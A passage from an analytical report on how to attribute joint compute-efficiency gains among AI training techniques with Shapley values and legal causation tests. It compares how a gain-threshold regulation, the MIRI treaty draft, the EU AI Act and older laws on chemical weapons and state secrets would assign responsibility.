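P, Q and R, the techniques that looked independent in pairs, also give 1.80× together. Each has a Shapley value of 1.22×, the same as X, Y and Z, which have no effect until all three are present. A single share per technique therefore doesn't show how the techniques interact.

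One remedy is to leave the joint part undivided. Wever and colleagues use a quantity that mathematicians call a Möbius interaction and game theorists a Harsanyi dividend. It is the part of a group's value that no smaller group inside it explains:

m(S) = v(S) − (the sum of m over all smaller groups within S)

The dividend of A and B converts back from logs to their synergy ratio of 1.30. The dividend of P, Q and R converts to 1.35, the triple's unexplained gain calculated earlier, and that of X, Y and Z converts to the full 1.80. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its group.

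Ten techniques have 1,023 dividends, too many to report usefully. Interaction indices condense them, each in a different way, into figures for single techniques and small groups. A positive figure for a group means synergy, and a negative one means overlap.

The oldest index, the Shapley interaction index, keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single techniques and adds a figure for each pair. Its main drawback, noted in *Faith-Shap* (2022), is that the figures no longer sum to the total once groups are included. For A, B and the pair, it gives 1.20×, 1.25× and 1.30×, which multiply to 1.95× instead of 1.50×, because the joint gain is counted in the pair's figure and again in the shares of A and B. The index defined in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) preserves the total, and the paper proves that no other index meets the same five conditions. It gives A 1.05×, B 1.10× and the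 pair 1.30×, which multiply to 1.50×. *Faith-Shap* proposes a third index, which uses the figures for small groups that best reproduce the results of all the recipes.

For a regulator, the Shapley–Taylor figures are the most informative of these because they show that most of the gain exists only in the combination. They mislead if the report limits the index to groups that are too small. When limited to pairs, for example, the index gives each pair among X, Y and Z a figure of 1.22×, although no pair has any effect by itself.

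A positive interaction doesn't mean that a combination is strong, either. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on Llama 3.1 8B, using questions that require facts from several documents. Scores run from 0 to 1. Tool use had by far the largest Shapley value, at 0.177, and planning had a negative one, −0.029. Liu also reports a dividend of 0.175 for a group of three components, nearly as large as the value of tool use itself. The scores behind it are less impressive:

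| Components | Score, full sweep | Score, average of ten repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tool use, structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tool use, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| All three | 0.271 | 0.220 |

Structured reasoning and reflection each make the agent worse, but adding both undoes most of the harm. The calculation therefore shows a positive synergy, although tool use alone scores higher than all three components together. The synergy may be mostly noise. In an agent with tool use, the interaction between the other two components is 0.126 in the full sweep (0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284) but only 0.045 in the ten repeats. Liu's confidence interval for the dividend runs from 0.004 to 0.352, and he calls the finding exploratory.

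### The cost in training runs

Calculating exact Shapley values requires running every combination of changes. For n changes, that means 2ⁿ − 2 runs in addition to the baseline and the run with all the changes, according to Mei and Lin (2026) in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, a methods paper on bank loss forecasts.

When that takes too many runs, the usual approach is to sample orders at random and average over them. Each order needs at most n − 1 additional runs, one for every intermediate recipe. The gains in each order multiply to the joint gain, so the estimated shares do too, however few orders are sampled.

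| Techniques | Every combination | 100 random orders, at most | One order and its reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 900 | 18 |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 1,900 | 38 |

The sampling error of a share is the standard deviation of the technique's gain across orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders. Suppose a technique in a large recipe is worth 1.05× in half the orders and 1.36× in the other half, as A is. The standard deviation is then 0.13 on the log scale, and sampling 100 orders reduces the error to about 1.3%. With ten techniques, 100 orders could take almost as many training runs as the exact calculation. With 20, they take far fewer runs than the exact calculation, but 1,900 is still a lot.

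Mei and Lin recommend pairing each order with its reverse. If techniques interact only in pairs, one order and its reverse are enough to give the exact Shapley values, because the joint part of each pair's gain goes to one member in the first order and to the other in the reverse. A regulator with good reason to rule out larger interactions could therefore calculate the shares of ten techniques with 18 additional runs. The method fails for X, Y and Z, because the order X, Y, Z credits the whole gain to Z and its reverse credits it all to X, so Y gets no credit.

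Moehle and colleagues suggest sampling individual additions instead of whole orders. In their test with ten features, this gave a smaller error for the same number of distinct simulations. However, the shares then need rescaling so that they sum to the total.

Grouping techniques reduces the number of recipes needed even further. The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, averages only over orders that keep the members of each group together. With ten techniques in two groups of five, such as changes to the data and changes to the optimizer, it needs at most 124 recipes, compared with 1,024 without grouping. Mei and Lin stress that the Owen value divides the gain differently and isn't a faster way to compute the Shapley value, so whoever uses it has to justify the groups.

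### Scale and baseline

Critics of Shapley values have mostly focused on their use in explaining a trained model's individual predictions. Several of their objections also apply to dividing a gain among training techniques.

The shares depend on the scale of measurement. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises this issue for models whose output can be a probability, the log of the odds or a yes-or-no decision. In the running example the effect is tiny, with A getting 44% of the joint gain on the log scale and 45% on the CEG itself. With only two techniques, the one that does better alone also gets the larger share on any scale that keeps the recipes in the same order.

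With three techniques, the choice of scale can change which one gets the larger share. Suppose X gives 1.20× alone and Y gives nothing alone, but with Z in the recipe X brings the total to 2.00× and Y brings it to 2.30×. The difference between the shares of X and Y is half the difference between them alone plus half the difference between them alongside Z. X gets the larger share on the log scale (0.182 − 0.140 is positive), and Y gets the larger share on the CEG scale (0.20 − 0.30 is negative). A regulator can avoid disputes by fixing the scale in advance, and the log of the CEG is the obvious candidate. Fixing the scale makes the shares predictable, though it does not show that the other scale is wrong.

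The baseline is a more serious problem. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list a series of methods that are all justified by Shapley's uniqueness result but give different answers. The theorem fixes the shares only after someone has chosen v, which requires deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. They trained a simple model to predict the progress of diabetes, and it used only three of the ten patient measurements. A popular method that fills in missing features from similar patients still gave credit to the other seven.

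Sundararajan and Najmi still use Shapley values, but they recommend defining a feature's absence as its value in a stated baseline, and they prove a separate uniqueness result for it. This version suits training techniques well, because leaving a technique out already means using whatever the baseline recipe has in its place.

But someone still has to choose the baseline recipe, and that choice can decide the outcome. If B becomes standard practice and the regulator moves it into the baseline, A's share rises from 1.20× to 1.36×, above the threshold, although A itself hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity by replacing Llama 3 with GPT-3.5 as the default model on the robot tasks. The sizes of the Shapley values shifted. The ranking of the tested models held for 92% of pairs in reasoning and 86% in action, but for only 72% in planning and 58% in reflection, where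 chance alone would give 50%. They consider the method robust because they care about rankings, but a threshold depends on the sizes of the values.

### Splitting one technique into two

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the shares also depend on how one counts the contributors. In its example, adding an exact copy of one feature to a two-feature model changes every feature's share but leaves the model's predictions the same.

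The same happens to A and B. The table shows A's share and the combined share of everything that makes up B, first for the original pair, then with a duplicate of B in the list, and finally with B split into two halves that are useless without each other.

| Techniques in the list | A | All of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.20× | 1.25× |
| A, B and a duplicate of B | 1.25× | 1.20× |
| A and the two halves of B | 1.15× | 1.31× |

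When B has a duplicate, A comes after at least one version of B in two thirds of the orders, up from half, so it gets credit for the joint gain more often. If B is instead split into halves, A comes after both in only a third of the orders. All three rows describe the same recipe with the same 1.50× gain.

Developers could exploit this by publishing one technique as two, in separate papers. Each half of B has a share of only 1.14×, so a threshold of 1.20× would restrict B as a whole but permit both halves.

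If the regulator puts the two halves in one group, the Owen value restores the original shares of 1.25× for the group and 1.20× for A. Someone must still decide which changes belong together, just as someone had to decide whether stronger weight decay was a new technique. Mei and Lin advise defining the groups before anyone sees the results.

### Combinations nobody would train

The Shapley average includes every combination, however odd, which is a real problem when it is used to explain predictions. Kumar and colleagues describe a model in which the third feature is always the product of the first two. Calculating Shapley values by changing features separately means giving the model inputs that break this rule. Such inputs did not occur in training, so the model's outputs on them are close to arbitrary. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) makes the related point that every group of players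 is acceptable in Shapley's original setting, while some sets of features should not count at all in explanation.

The first difficulty does not apply to training recipes, because a separate model is trained for each combination, so the result for even an odd recipe is a true measurement of that recipe. The second difficulty remains. For example, the later improvements to the Muon optimizer in the NanoGPT speedrun have no meaning in a recipe without Muon. Other combinations would run but perform so badly that no developer would consider them, and they could still change the average considerably.

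Mei and Lin solve this by merging inputs that can't vary separately. Another solution is to average only over sensible orders. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) does this for predictions by placing causes before their effects, and one could likewise require Muon to come before its improvements. Kumar and colleagues object that the answer then depends heavily on how much the analyst claims to know about causes. The restriction can also go too far, since allowing only one order of A and B would give the same result as sequential ablation.

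### An even split as a convention

Even if everyone agrees on the scale, the baseline, the list of techniques and the permitted combinations, why should A and B divide the extra gain equally?

The axioms require this, but they are open to dispute. Kumar and colleagues point out that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all the axioms together, and that dropping one allows other rules. An example is the scaling that Gundlach and colleagues use to make separate gains match the total. This scaling puts B over the threshold when applied to the add-one-in gains.

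Monotonicity is a good reason to prefer the Shapley value to that rule. It requires that if a technique's contribution does not fall in any recipe, its share must not fall either. Moehle and colleagues cite a later theorem that reaches the Shapley formula using monotonicity in place of additivity. Suppose someone improves B so that every recipe containing it gains another 10%. B alone then gives 1.21× and the pair gives 1.65×, but A's contributions are still 1.05× over the baseline and 1.36× on top of B. The Shapley value leaves A's share at 1.20×, while scaling cuts it from 1.15× to 1.11×.

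That makes the Shapley value a well-behaved convention for dividing credit, but 1.20× is not the causal effect of A, because no developer who adds A will see a gain of 1.20×, with or without B in the recipe. Moehle and colleagues suggest using attribution to set bonuses. A convention is enough for that, since the money has to be divided somehow and everyone can accept the rule beforehand. A regulator deciding whether to ban A needs the measured gains instead. The recipe's gain falls from 1.50× to 1.10× without A and to 1.05× without B, so banning either would bring it below the threshold.

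## Who crosses the threshold when the gain is joint

In the running example, one laboratory published A, a second published B a year later, and a third trained a model with both and reached 1.50×. Banning either technique would bring the recipe below the 1.30× threshold, but that does not settle which laboratory crossed it. A rule could assign responsibility to the last contributor, to every contributor whose technique was necessary, to each contributor with a large enough share of the gain, or to whoever combined the techniques in one recipe. It could also stop the training run without holding anyone responsible.

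| Who answers for the gain | Result in the running example | Recipes to test for n techniques |
|---|---|---|
| The last contributor | B's laboratory is over the threshold | 3 |
| Every necessary contributor | A's and B's laboratories are both over | n + 2 |
| Each contributor by share | Nobody is over | 2ⁿ |
| The combiner | The third laboratory is over | 2 |
| No person, only the run | The run may not go ahead | 2 |

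The last column includes the baseline but does not account for tuning. Rules aimed at the combiner or the run are the easiest to apply because they require only the total gain.

If the last contributor is responsible, what a laboratory may publish depends on what others have already published. With A in the recipe, the next technique can add at most about 1.24× (1.30/1.05) without crossing the threshold, and B adds 1.43×. Laboratories would therefore have a reason to publish early, before testing a technique properly. The rule also doesn't settle who is responsible when two papers appear in the same week. And if the second laboratory tested B only on the baseline, it measured 1.10× and had no sign that the combined gain would cross the threshold.

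Holding every necessary contributor responsible makes the dates irrelevant. The recipe needs both techniques to cross the threshold, so both laboratories count as crossing it. The drawback is that A's legal status changes a year after publication because of work its authors had no part in.

Only the third laboratory certainly knew of both techniques, and only its decision to combine them produced a recipe above the threshold. However, it may not have known the joint gain until it had trained a first model. A rule aimed at whoever combines the techniques also leaves everyone else free to publish them separately.

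An inspector can stop a run without deciding who is at fault, but only if the inspector can see the run. The inspector compares the full recipe with the baseline and refuses permission if the gain is above 1.30×, regardless of who invented the techniques.

### How much a share rule lets through

A rule that compares Shapley shares with the threshold lets the 1.50× recipe through, since the shares are only 1.20× and 1.25×. How much more it would let through depends on the number of contributors. If n techniques have equal shares of a joint gain G, each share is the nth root of G. With a threshold of T, every share passes as long as

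G^(1/n) ≤ T, or equivalently G ≤ Tⁿ

Equal shares are the worst case for the regulator because they allow the largest total gain without any share crossing the threshold. The table uses the 1.30× threshold and, as before, the 8.4-month halving time from Ho and colleagues.

| Equal contributors | Largest joint gain permitted | Historical progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30× | about 3 months |
| 2 | 1.69× | about 6 months |
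| 3 | 2.20× | about 10 months |
| 5 | 3.71× | about 16 months |
| 10 | 13.8× | about 32 months |

A regulator could lower the threshold for each share to the nth root of 1.30 for n contributors, which is 1.14× for two and 1.05× for five. The shares multiply to the total, so whenever the total exceeds 1.30×, at least one share must exceed the lower threshold. But this rule would also flag some recipes whose total is within the limit. If one technique gives a 1.20× gain and a second gives none, the total is only 1.20×, yet the first technique's share is above 1.14×. The regulator would also have to know the number of contributors, which developers can change by splitting a technique in two.

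It would be simpler to compare the total with the threshold and use shares only to divide the consequences, such as a fine.

### The pivotal contributor

The Shapley value divides a gain among its contributors, but a regulator with a threshold may care more about who took the total over it. In a given order, the pivotal contributor is the one whose addition takes the total over the threshold. If A comes first, adding B raises the running total from 1.05× to 1.50×, so B is pivotal, while in the reverse order A is pivotal.

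Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik built a measure of voting power on this idea in 1954. The Shapley–Shubik index of a contributor is the fraction of all possible orders in which that contributor is pivotal:

index of i = (orders in which i is pivotal) / n!

This is the ordinary Shapley value with v redefined as 1 for any recipe above the threshold and 0 for any other, so adding a technique counts only when it takes the recipe over the threshold. A and B each have an index of one half.

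The index can differ considerably from a share of the gain. For example, three independent techniques with gains of 1.20×, 1.15× and 1.10× have a combined gain of about 1.52×.

| Gain alone | Share of the log gain | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20× | 44% | 67% |
| 1.15× | 33% | 17% |
| 1.10× | 23% | 17% |

The strongest technique crosses the threshold when combined with either of the others (1.38× or 1.32×), but the two weaker ones together reach only 1.27×, which is not enough. The strongest is pivotal in four of the six orders in which the techniques can be added, and each of the others is pivotal in one. The 1.15× technique gets no more credit than the 1.10× technique because its larger gain doesn't change which combinations cross the threshold.

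When the full recipe is over the threshold, the indices add up to 1, so the index always assigns responsibility to at least one technique, whereas a share rule can assign it to none. The index needs an extra convention for techniques that can lower performance, such as dropout in the ResNet experiments, because a recipe might then cross the threshold, fall back and cross again as techniques are added. It also suits fines better than bans, because a regulator can charge a laboratory part of a fine but cannot partly ban a technique.

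### When any two of three techniques are enough

Suppose D, E and F each give 1.10× alone, any two give 1.40×, and all three give 1.45×. If a developer trains a model with all three, which of them took the recipe over 1.30×?

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which something causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Without D, the recipe still has E and F and gives 1.40×. Removing E or F instead gives the same result. None of the three is therefore a but-for cause, although nothing else took the recipe over the threshold, so no one would be responsible under a rule that holds every necessary contributor responsible.

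Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, consider the but-for test inadequate for reasons like this, although it is the dominant test in modern philosophy, law and economics. They favour the NESS test, under which a cause is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set. Wright set out this test in 1985. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains that he built on earlier work by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose test was nearly identical.

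Under this test, D is a cause if some set of techniques in the recipe is enough to cross the threshold with D but not without it. D and E form such a set, because together they give 1.40× and E alone gives 1.10×, so D is a cause. By the same reasoning, the pairs E–F and D–F show that E and F are also causes.

The NESS test gives a yes or no, and the Shapley–Shubik index adds a number, here one third for each technique. Whichever technique comes second is pivotal, and each comes second in two of the six possible orders of the three techniques.

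Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure something else. Their degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the contributor in question. Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

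For D, one change is enough. Removing E leaves D and F, which give 1.40×, and then removing D lowers this to 1.10×. So k is 1, and D's degree of responsibility is one half. E and F have the same degree. The three degrees add up to 1.5, which can exceed 1 because they are not shares of a total.

The next table adds a more extreme case: a developer who combines 20 independent techniques worth 1.02× each, for a total of about 1.49×. Any 14 of them give 1.32×, which is enough to cross the threshold, while 13 give 1.29× and fall short.

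| Test | A and B | D, E and F | Twenty small techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | Both | None | None |
| NESS causes | Both | All three | All twenty |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | 1/20 each |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1/7 each |

*Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand, 2019) objects to a similar idea, the "causal set", in the latest Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. Weigand warns that courts could find causation where someone's conduct was neither a but-for cause of the harm nor enough to produce it, which is exactly the case with D. But rejecting the idea would mean concluding that a recipe crossed the threshold with no cause at all. Weigand's objection is stronger for the twenty small techniques. If saving 2% of the compute makes a laboratory a cause of the crossing, almost every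 published improvement would qualify, and a regulator who restricted all NESS causes would restrict most of the field.

The but-for test is still right for a regulator who can ban only a single technique, because banning D alone would leave developers with a 1.40× gain. The degree of responsibility is more useful for planning a wider ban. Its reciprocal is the smallest number of techniques, including the one being assessed, that must be removed for the recipe to fall below the threshold. That number is one for A and B, two for D, E and F, and seven for each of the twenty. If penalties were based on the degree of responsibility, developers could reduce them by adding techniques. In a recipe with only D and E, each has a degree of 1, and adding F halves both degrees while raising the gain by less than 4%.

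Independent discovery also makes attribution difficult. Suppose a fourth laboratory was about to publish B when the second laboratory published it. Without the second laboratory, the third would have learned B from the fourth, so the second is not a but-for cause of the 1.50× recipe.

Chockler and Halpern discuss a case with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Their method holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, and so counts Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's. By analogy, the laboratory whose paper the third laboratory read is a cause, but the laboratory with the unpublished draft is not. Suzy's degree of responsibility is less certain. It is 1 if we may imagine Billy's accurate throw missing, and 1/2 if we rule that out as unreasonable.

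### How courts divide a harm with several causes

When several people cause a harm together, American law generally makes each person liable for a part if there is a reasonable way to divide the harm. If there isn't, each may be liable for the whole.

The American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, known as CERCLA or Superfund, puts the burden of proof on the polluter. Harkins quotes the federal appeals court decision in *O'Neil v. Picillo*, under which a court divides damages only if the defendant can demonstrate that the harm is divisible.

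Two independent techniques would pass that test easily, since each adds the same log gain regardless of the order in which they are applied. A and B would have more difficulty because 0.261 of their joint log gain of 0.405 exists only when both are present. Under the Superfund approach, A's laboratory would be responsible for the full 1.50× gain unless it could show a reasonable way to separate the two contributions.

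The laboratories would then have a reason to pay for ablations, which regulators would otherwise have to fund. But each would choose the method that suited it. A's laboratory could submit the add-one-in figure of 1.05× and B's laboratory its own 1.10×, and no one would be accountable for the rest of the joint gain. The regulator would therefore have to prescribe the method as well as the burden of proof.

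Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, use cooperative game theory to find divisions of liability that a court could defend. They start from the "potential damage" of each group of wrongdoers, which an earlier version of the paper defines as the damage the group would have caused without the others. A division is acceptable if no group can object to it, and game theorists call the set of acceptable divisions the core.

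With log gain in place of damage, the core of the running example requires A to bear at least the 0.049 it would have produced alone, and B at least 0.095. Since the two shares must add up to 0.405, A can bear at most 0.310. Converted back to CEGs, A's share can be anywhere from 1.05× to 1.36×, with B taking the rest, from 1.43× down to 1.10×. The ends of this range are the two sequential ablations, and the Shapley value lies in the middle. This range is wide, so the court needs some other reason to choose a point within it.

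A weighted Shapley value divides each joint part in proportion to a set of weights instead of equally. Dehez and Ferey show that every weighted Shapley value gives an acceptable judgment, and that every acceptable judgment corresponds to some set of weights. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, they connect the weighted value to the latest Restatement, under which courts apportion first by causation and then by responsibility. In the running example, the causation step would assign each laboratory the gain its technique produces alone, and the responsibility step would divide the remaining 0.261.

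The weights can decide whether either paper crosses the threshold. Suppose the regulator holds B three times as responsible as A for the joint part, because A was already public when B was published. A's share is then 0.049 plus a quarter of 0.261, or 1.12×. B's is 0.095 plus three quarters of 0.261, or 1.34×, so B crosses the threshold. B crosses if it is assigned more than about 64% of the joint part, and A crosses if it is assigned more than about 82%. Otherwise, neither does.

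The method can fail when techniques overlap. The two data filters from earlier give 1.10× each and 1.12× together. If each filter must be credited with at least the gain it gives alone, the shares multiply to at least 1.21×. That exceeds the combined gain of 1.12×, so no judgment about how to divide it is acceptable.

Napel and Welter (2022), in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, reach the unweighted Shapley value for a different kind of case, where firms that fixed prices must compensate their customers. They require, among other things, that two firms with identical effects on the harm pay the same, and that the division not depend on the unit of account. Measuring damages in dollars instead of euros multiplies every figure by the same number, but switching from CEGs to their logarithms does not, so a regulator cannot use the second condition to choose between those two scales.

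All these methods divide a sum of money after a court has established a harm that someone has to pay for. A small share of the damage does not exempt anyone from liability. If a regulator followed the same order, the joint gain of 1.50× would establish the violation, and each party's share would affect only the size of its penalty.

### What the author of A could have known

The first laboratory published A before B existed, so punishing it for the later combination would hold it responsible for something it could not have checked.

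Chockler and Halpern separate this from causation with a second measure, the degree of blame. It is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting:

blame = Σ (probability of a situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation)

Suppose the researchers who published A thought there was a 2% chance that someone would find a partner technique that took the total over the threshold. Their degree of responsibility would be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so their blame is 0.02. If the researchers who published B had read the paper on A and thought there was a 50% chance of a strong joint effect, their blame is 0.5. The third laboratory's blame is close to 1 if it measured the combination in a small run before starting a large one.

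In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If ten laboratories each publish a modest technique, and one technique later turns out to be the one that B needed, the laboratory that published it is in the same position as the marksman with live bullets. It did nothing that the other nine did not do, which is a good reason not to single it out for punishment.

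The measure can use what people knew or what they should have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects is blameless by the first standard, but may be very much to blame by the second if the medical literature describes them. The second standard is stricter for B's authors than for A's, because A was already public and B's authors could have tested the two together with one extra recipe. It can't reasonably cover everything in print. With 100 published techniques, B's authors would need 100 extra recipes to test B with each one, and would still miss a synergy that appears only when three techniques are combined.

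American injury law recognises a similar duty to anticipate what others will do. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, discuss a section of the Restatement under which conduct can be careless if it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. They give the example of Owen, who hands his car keys to a man he knows to be very drunk. A's developers differ from Owen because they did not know who would use A or with what, and because the third laboratory's conduct is improper only if the rules forbid the combination.

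It therefore seems fair to hold A's authors responsible for what they do after someone has measured the joint gain, since they then know what A can do with B, but not for publishing A. They could reasonably be required to stop helping others use A and B together and to report what they know.

A provision in Article IX of the MIRI draft fits this approach. It requires each state to set up secure infrastructure for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" that meet the conditions for Restricted Research. The article also requires states to penalise researchers who conduct such research, in proportion to the severity of the violation, but leaves open whether a prompt report would spare the finder a penalty. If it would not, a laboratory that accidentally found a 1.50× combination would have a reason not to report it.

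### Responsibility in the MIRI draft and in European guidelines

Under paragraph 4 of Article VIII, states must not "assist, encourage, or share" Banned Research. The paragraph lists funding, hosting, teaching, publishing and facilitating collaboration among the forms of help it covers. Scher and colleagues explain that the list is long so that each state remains responsible when a project is split between jurisdictions, such as when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

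The help does not have to be necessary. If three states each supplied one of D, E and F to a banned project, none could argue in its defense that the other two techniques would have been enough. In this respect the paragraph is closer to the NESS test than to the but-for test, and it may be wider than either.

It covers A and B less well. Suppose the three laboratories are in three countries. If the treaty's Research Controls division had not banned A or B, the first two states broke no rule by allowing publication. The division could later ban the combination, and the first state would then have to stop A's authors from advising the third laboratory on it. It is less clear whether leaving the old paper on A online would count as assistance. In the drafters' example, one company plans all the parts as a single project, whereas A and B became parts of the same project only when the third laboratory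 combined them.

The European Union's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, who develops a model (or has it developed) and places it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone else who later modifies the model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

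If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk (the most advanced ones) and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure more like a firm rule, though it too notes that the guidelines are not legally binding.

Part of the Commission's reasoning is that when someone modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how the risk will change, so the modifier has to assess it. The modifier's duties to document the model and its data cover only the modification. This is close to the treatment suggested above for A's authors, who would not be responsible for a later change they could not predict.

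Unlike a gain threshold, the one-third rule measures the modifier's compute rather than the resulting capability gain. If that compute were as useful as the original training compute, adding a third would be equivalent to a CEG of 1.33×, close to the threshold in the running example. But a modifier with better techniques could use 20% of the original compute and produce a model as good as one trained with 50% more compute than the original. That modifier would fall below the indicative criterion, although the Commission could still find the change in capabilities significant.

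The criterion also has the same gap as a share rule. Five successive modifiers could each add slightly less than a third of the compute already spent on the model, multiplying total compute by about 4.2 without any of them meeting the criterion. The guidelines' section on modifiers does not address such chains.

They do count the total to determine whether a model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who merges the weights of several models must include the compute that went into training all of them. The total excludes compute spent on research that leads to more efficient training techniques, so it would not include the experiments behind A and B. If the third laboratory placed its model on the European market, it would be the provider, and the inventors of A and B would have no duties for that model. With a gain of 1.50×, its model could stay under the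 threshold at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and match a baseline model trained with 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold.

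## How other laws treat combinations of permitted parts

Lawmakers in fields older than AI have also had to decide when a combination of permitted parts needs regulating. The table applies the tests from four of these fields to A and B.

| Field | What decides | Result for A and B, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | What the holder intends to do with the parts | Depends on the developer's purpose |
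| State secrets | Whether the parts together reveal something harmful that no single part reveals | Restricted, if the joint effect is serious enough |
| Combination drugs | Whether every ingredient contributes | Approved |
| Patents | Whether a skilled person would have expected the result | Probably an invention |

Under chemical-weapons and secrecy law, a strong joint effect is a reason to restrict a combination. Under drug and patent law, it counts in the combination's favour. A regulator of AI research could therefore borrow the methods used in drug and patent law to assess joint effects, but not the favourable treatment of strong ones.

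### Chemical weapons: purpose and quantity

A binary chemical weapon holds two chemicals in separate containers. They mix and form a nerve agent only when someone fires the shell. One of the two may be a common industrial chemical, so a ban that covered only finished poisons would leave the weapon legal until someone fired it.

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the parts of a chemical weapon are themselves chemical weapons, even when they are stored apart. The definition covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, the munitions that release them and the equipment for using those munitions, "together or separately". A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical.

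Taken literally, this would outlaw much of the chemical industry. The article therefore exempts chemicals that the holder intends for permitted purposes, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It means that the same chemical can be a raw material or part of a weapon, depending on what its holder intends. Intent is hard to prove directly, but quantities are good evidence of it. For example, a dye maker with 500 tonnes of a precursor and orders for only five would raise suspicion.

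The Convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, but inspectors use these only to decide what to track. Under the guidelines in a handbook from OPCW (2019), a chemical is a candidate for the strictest list if someone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, or if it otherwise poses a high risk. The ban covers a newly invented poison even before anyone adds it to a schedule.

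In a binary weapon, the treaty defines the "key component" as the precursor that plays the most important role in determining the toxic properties of the product and reacts rapidly with the others. Chemists can usually identify it from the structure of the final molecule. Neither technique A nor technique B can be identified as the key component in this way, because each raises the value of the other by the same factor and their Shapley values of 1.20× and 1.25× are too close.

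The distinction matters when a state destroys its stocks. Under the Convention's rules on the *Order of destruction*, a state that has to destroy some of the key component must also destroy a matching amount of the other, based on their weight ratio in that type of munition. Suppose a shell uses three kilograms of the key component for every two of the other, and a state declares 300 tonnes of the first and 260 of the second. Only 200 tonnes of the second are needed to match the first, so the state must destroy the excess 60 within two years of starting destruction. After that, it must destroy 20 tonnes of the second for every 30 of the first. The United States made binary artillery shells in the 1980s and later destroyed them under the Convention.

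The law also covers whoever does the combining. A plant that only loads filled containers into binary shells counts as a weapons production facility, even if it makes no chemicals. The third laboratory in the running example is in the same position as this plant.

Training recipes lack most of the features that make these rules workable. Chemicals take up space, run out and combine in fixed ratios, so an inspector who has weighed one component knows how much of the other to look for. A technique may be a few lines of code. One copy of the paper on A is enough for any number of training runs, and nobody can destroy A once it is public. The main quantity an inspector can check is compute, and a version of the "types and quantities" test might work there. For example, a company that claims to be training a model to read X-rays has no need to use 10²³ FLOP on general web text.

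Purpose alone is a poor guide, because developers on both sides of a gain threshold want a better model for less compute. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by defining any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation as having the aim of creating superintelligence. They presume the purpose from the violation, whereas the Convention uses purpose to decide whether there is a violation.

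The Convention also treats accidents more leniently. A plant that makes a Schedule 1 chemical as an unavoidable by-product of lawful work does not count as a weapons facility if the chemical is at most 3% of its total product and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. A similar exemption could protect a laboratory that found a 1.50× combination by accident in a small experiment, if its work was open to inspectors.

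### Unclassified facts that become secret together

United States secrecy law has the test that most resembles synergy. Under section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that

1. meets the order's standards for classification, and
2. is not otherwise revealed in the individual items.

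The order is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, issued new appeal procedures under it in August 2026 (ISOO, 2026). That month, ISOO's director wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* that the order defines the rules for classification. The compilation test is older than the order. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted identical wording from the previous order when it reported that the Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations. NASA's version, *Compilation* (2013) in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a compilation as an aggregate of pre-existing unclassified items.

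Applied to training gains, the second condition requires a joint part that neither technique shows alone, and the first requires that part to be serious in itself. The total gain from A and B is 1.50×, well over the 1.30× threshold, but the joint part alone, their synergy ratio, is about 1.299×, just below it. A regulator who copied the wording would catch surprising combinations but miss ordinary accumulation, such as the twenty small independent techniques that cross the threshold without any joint part.

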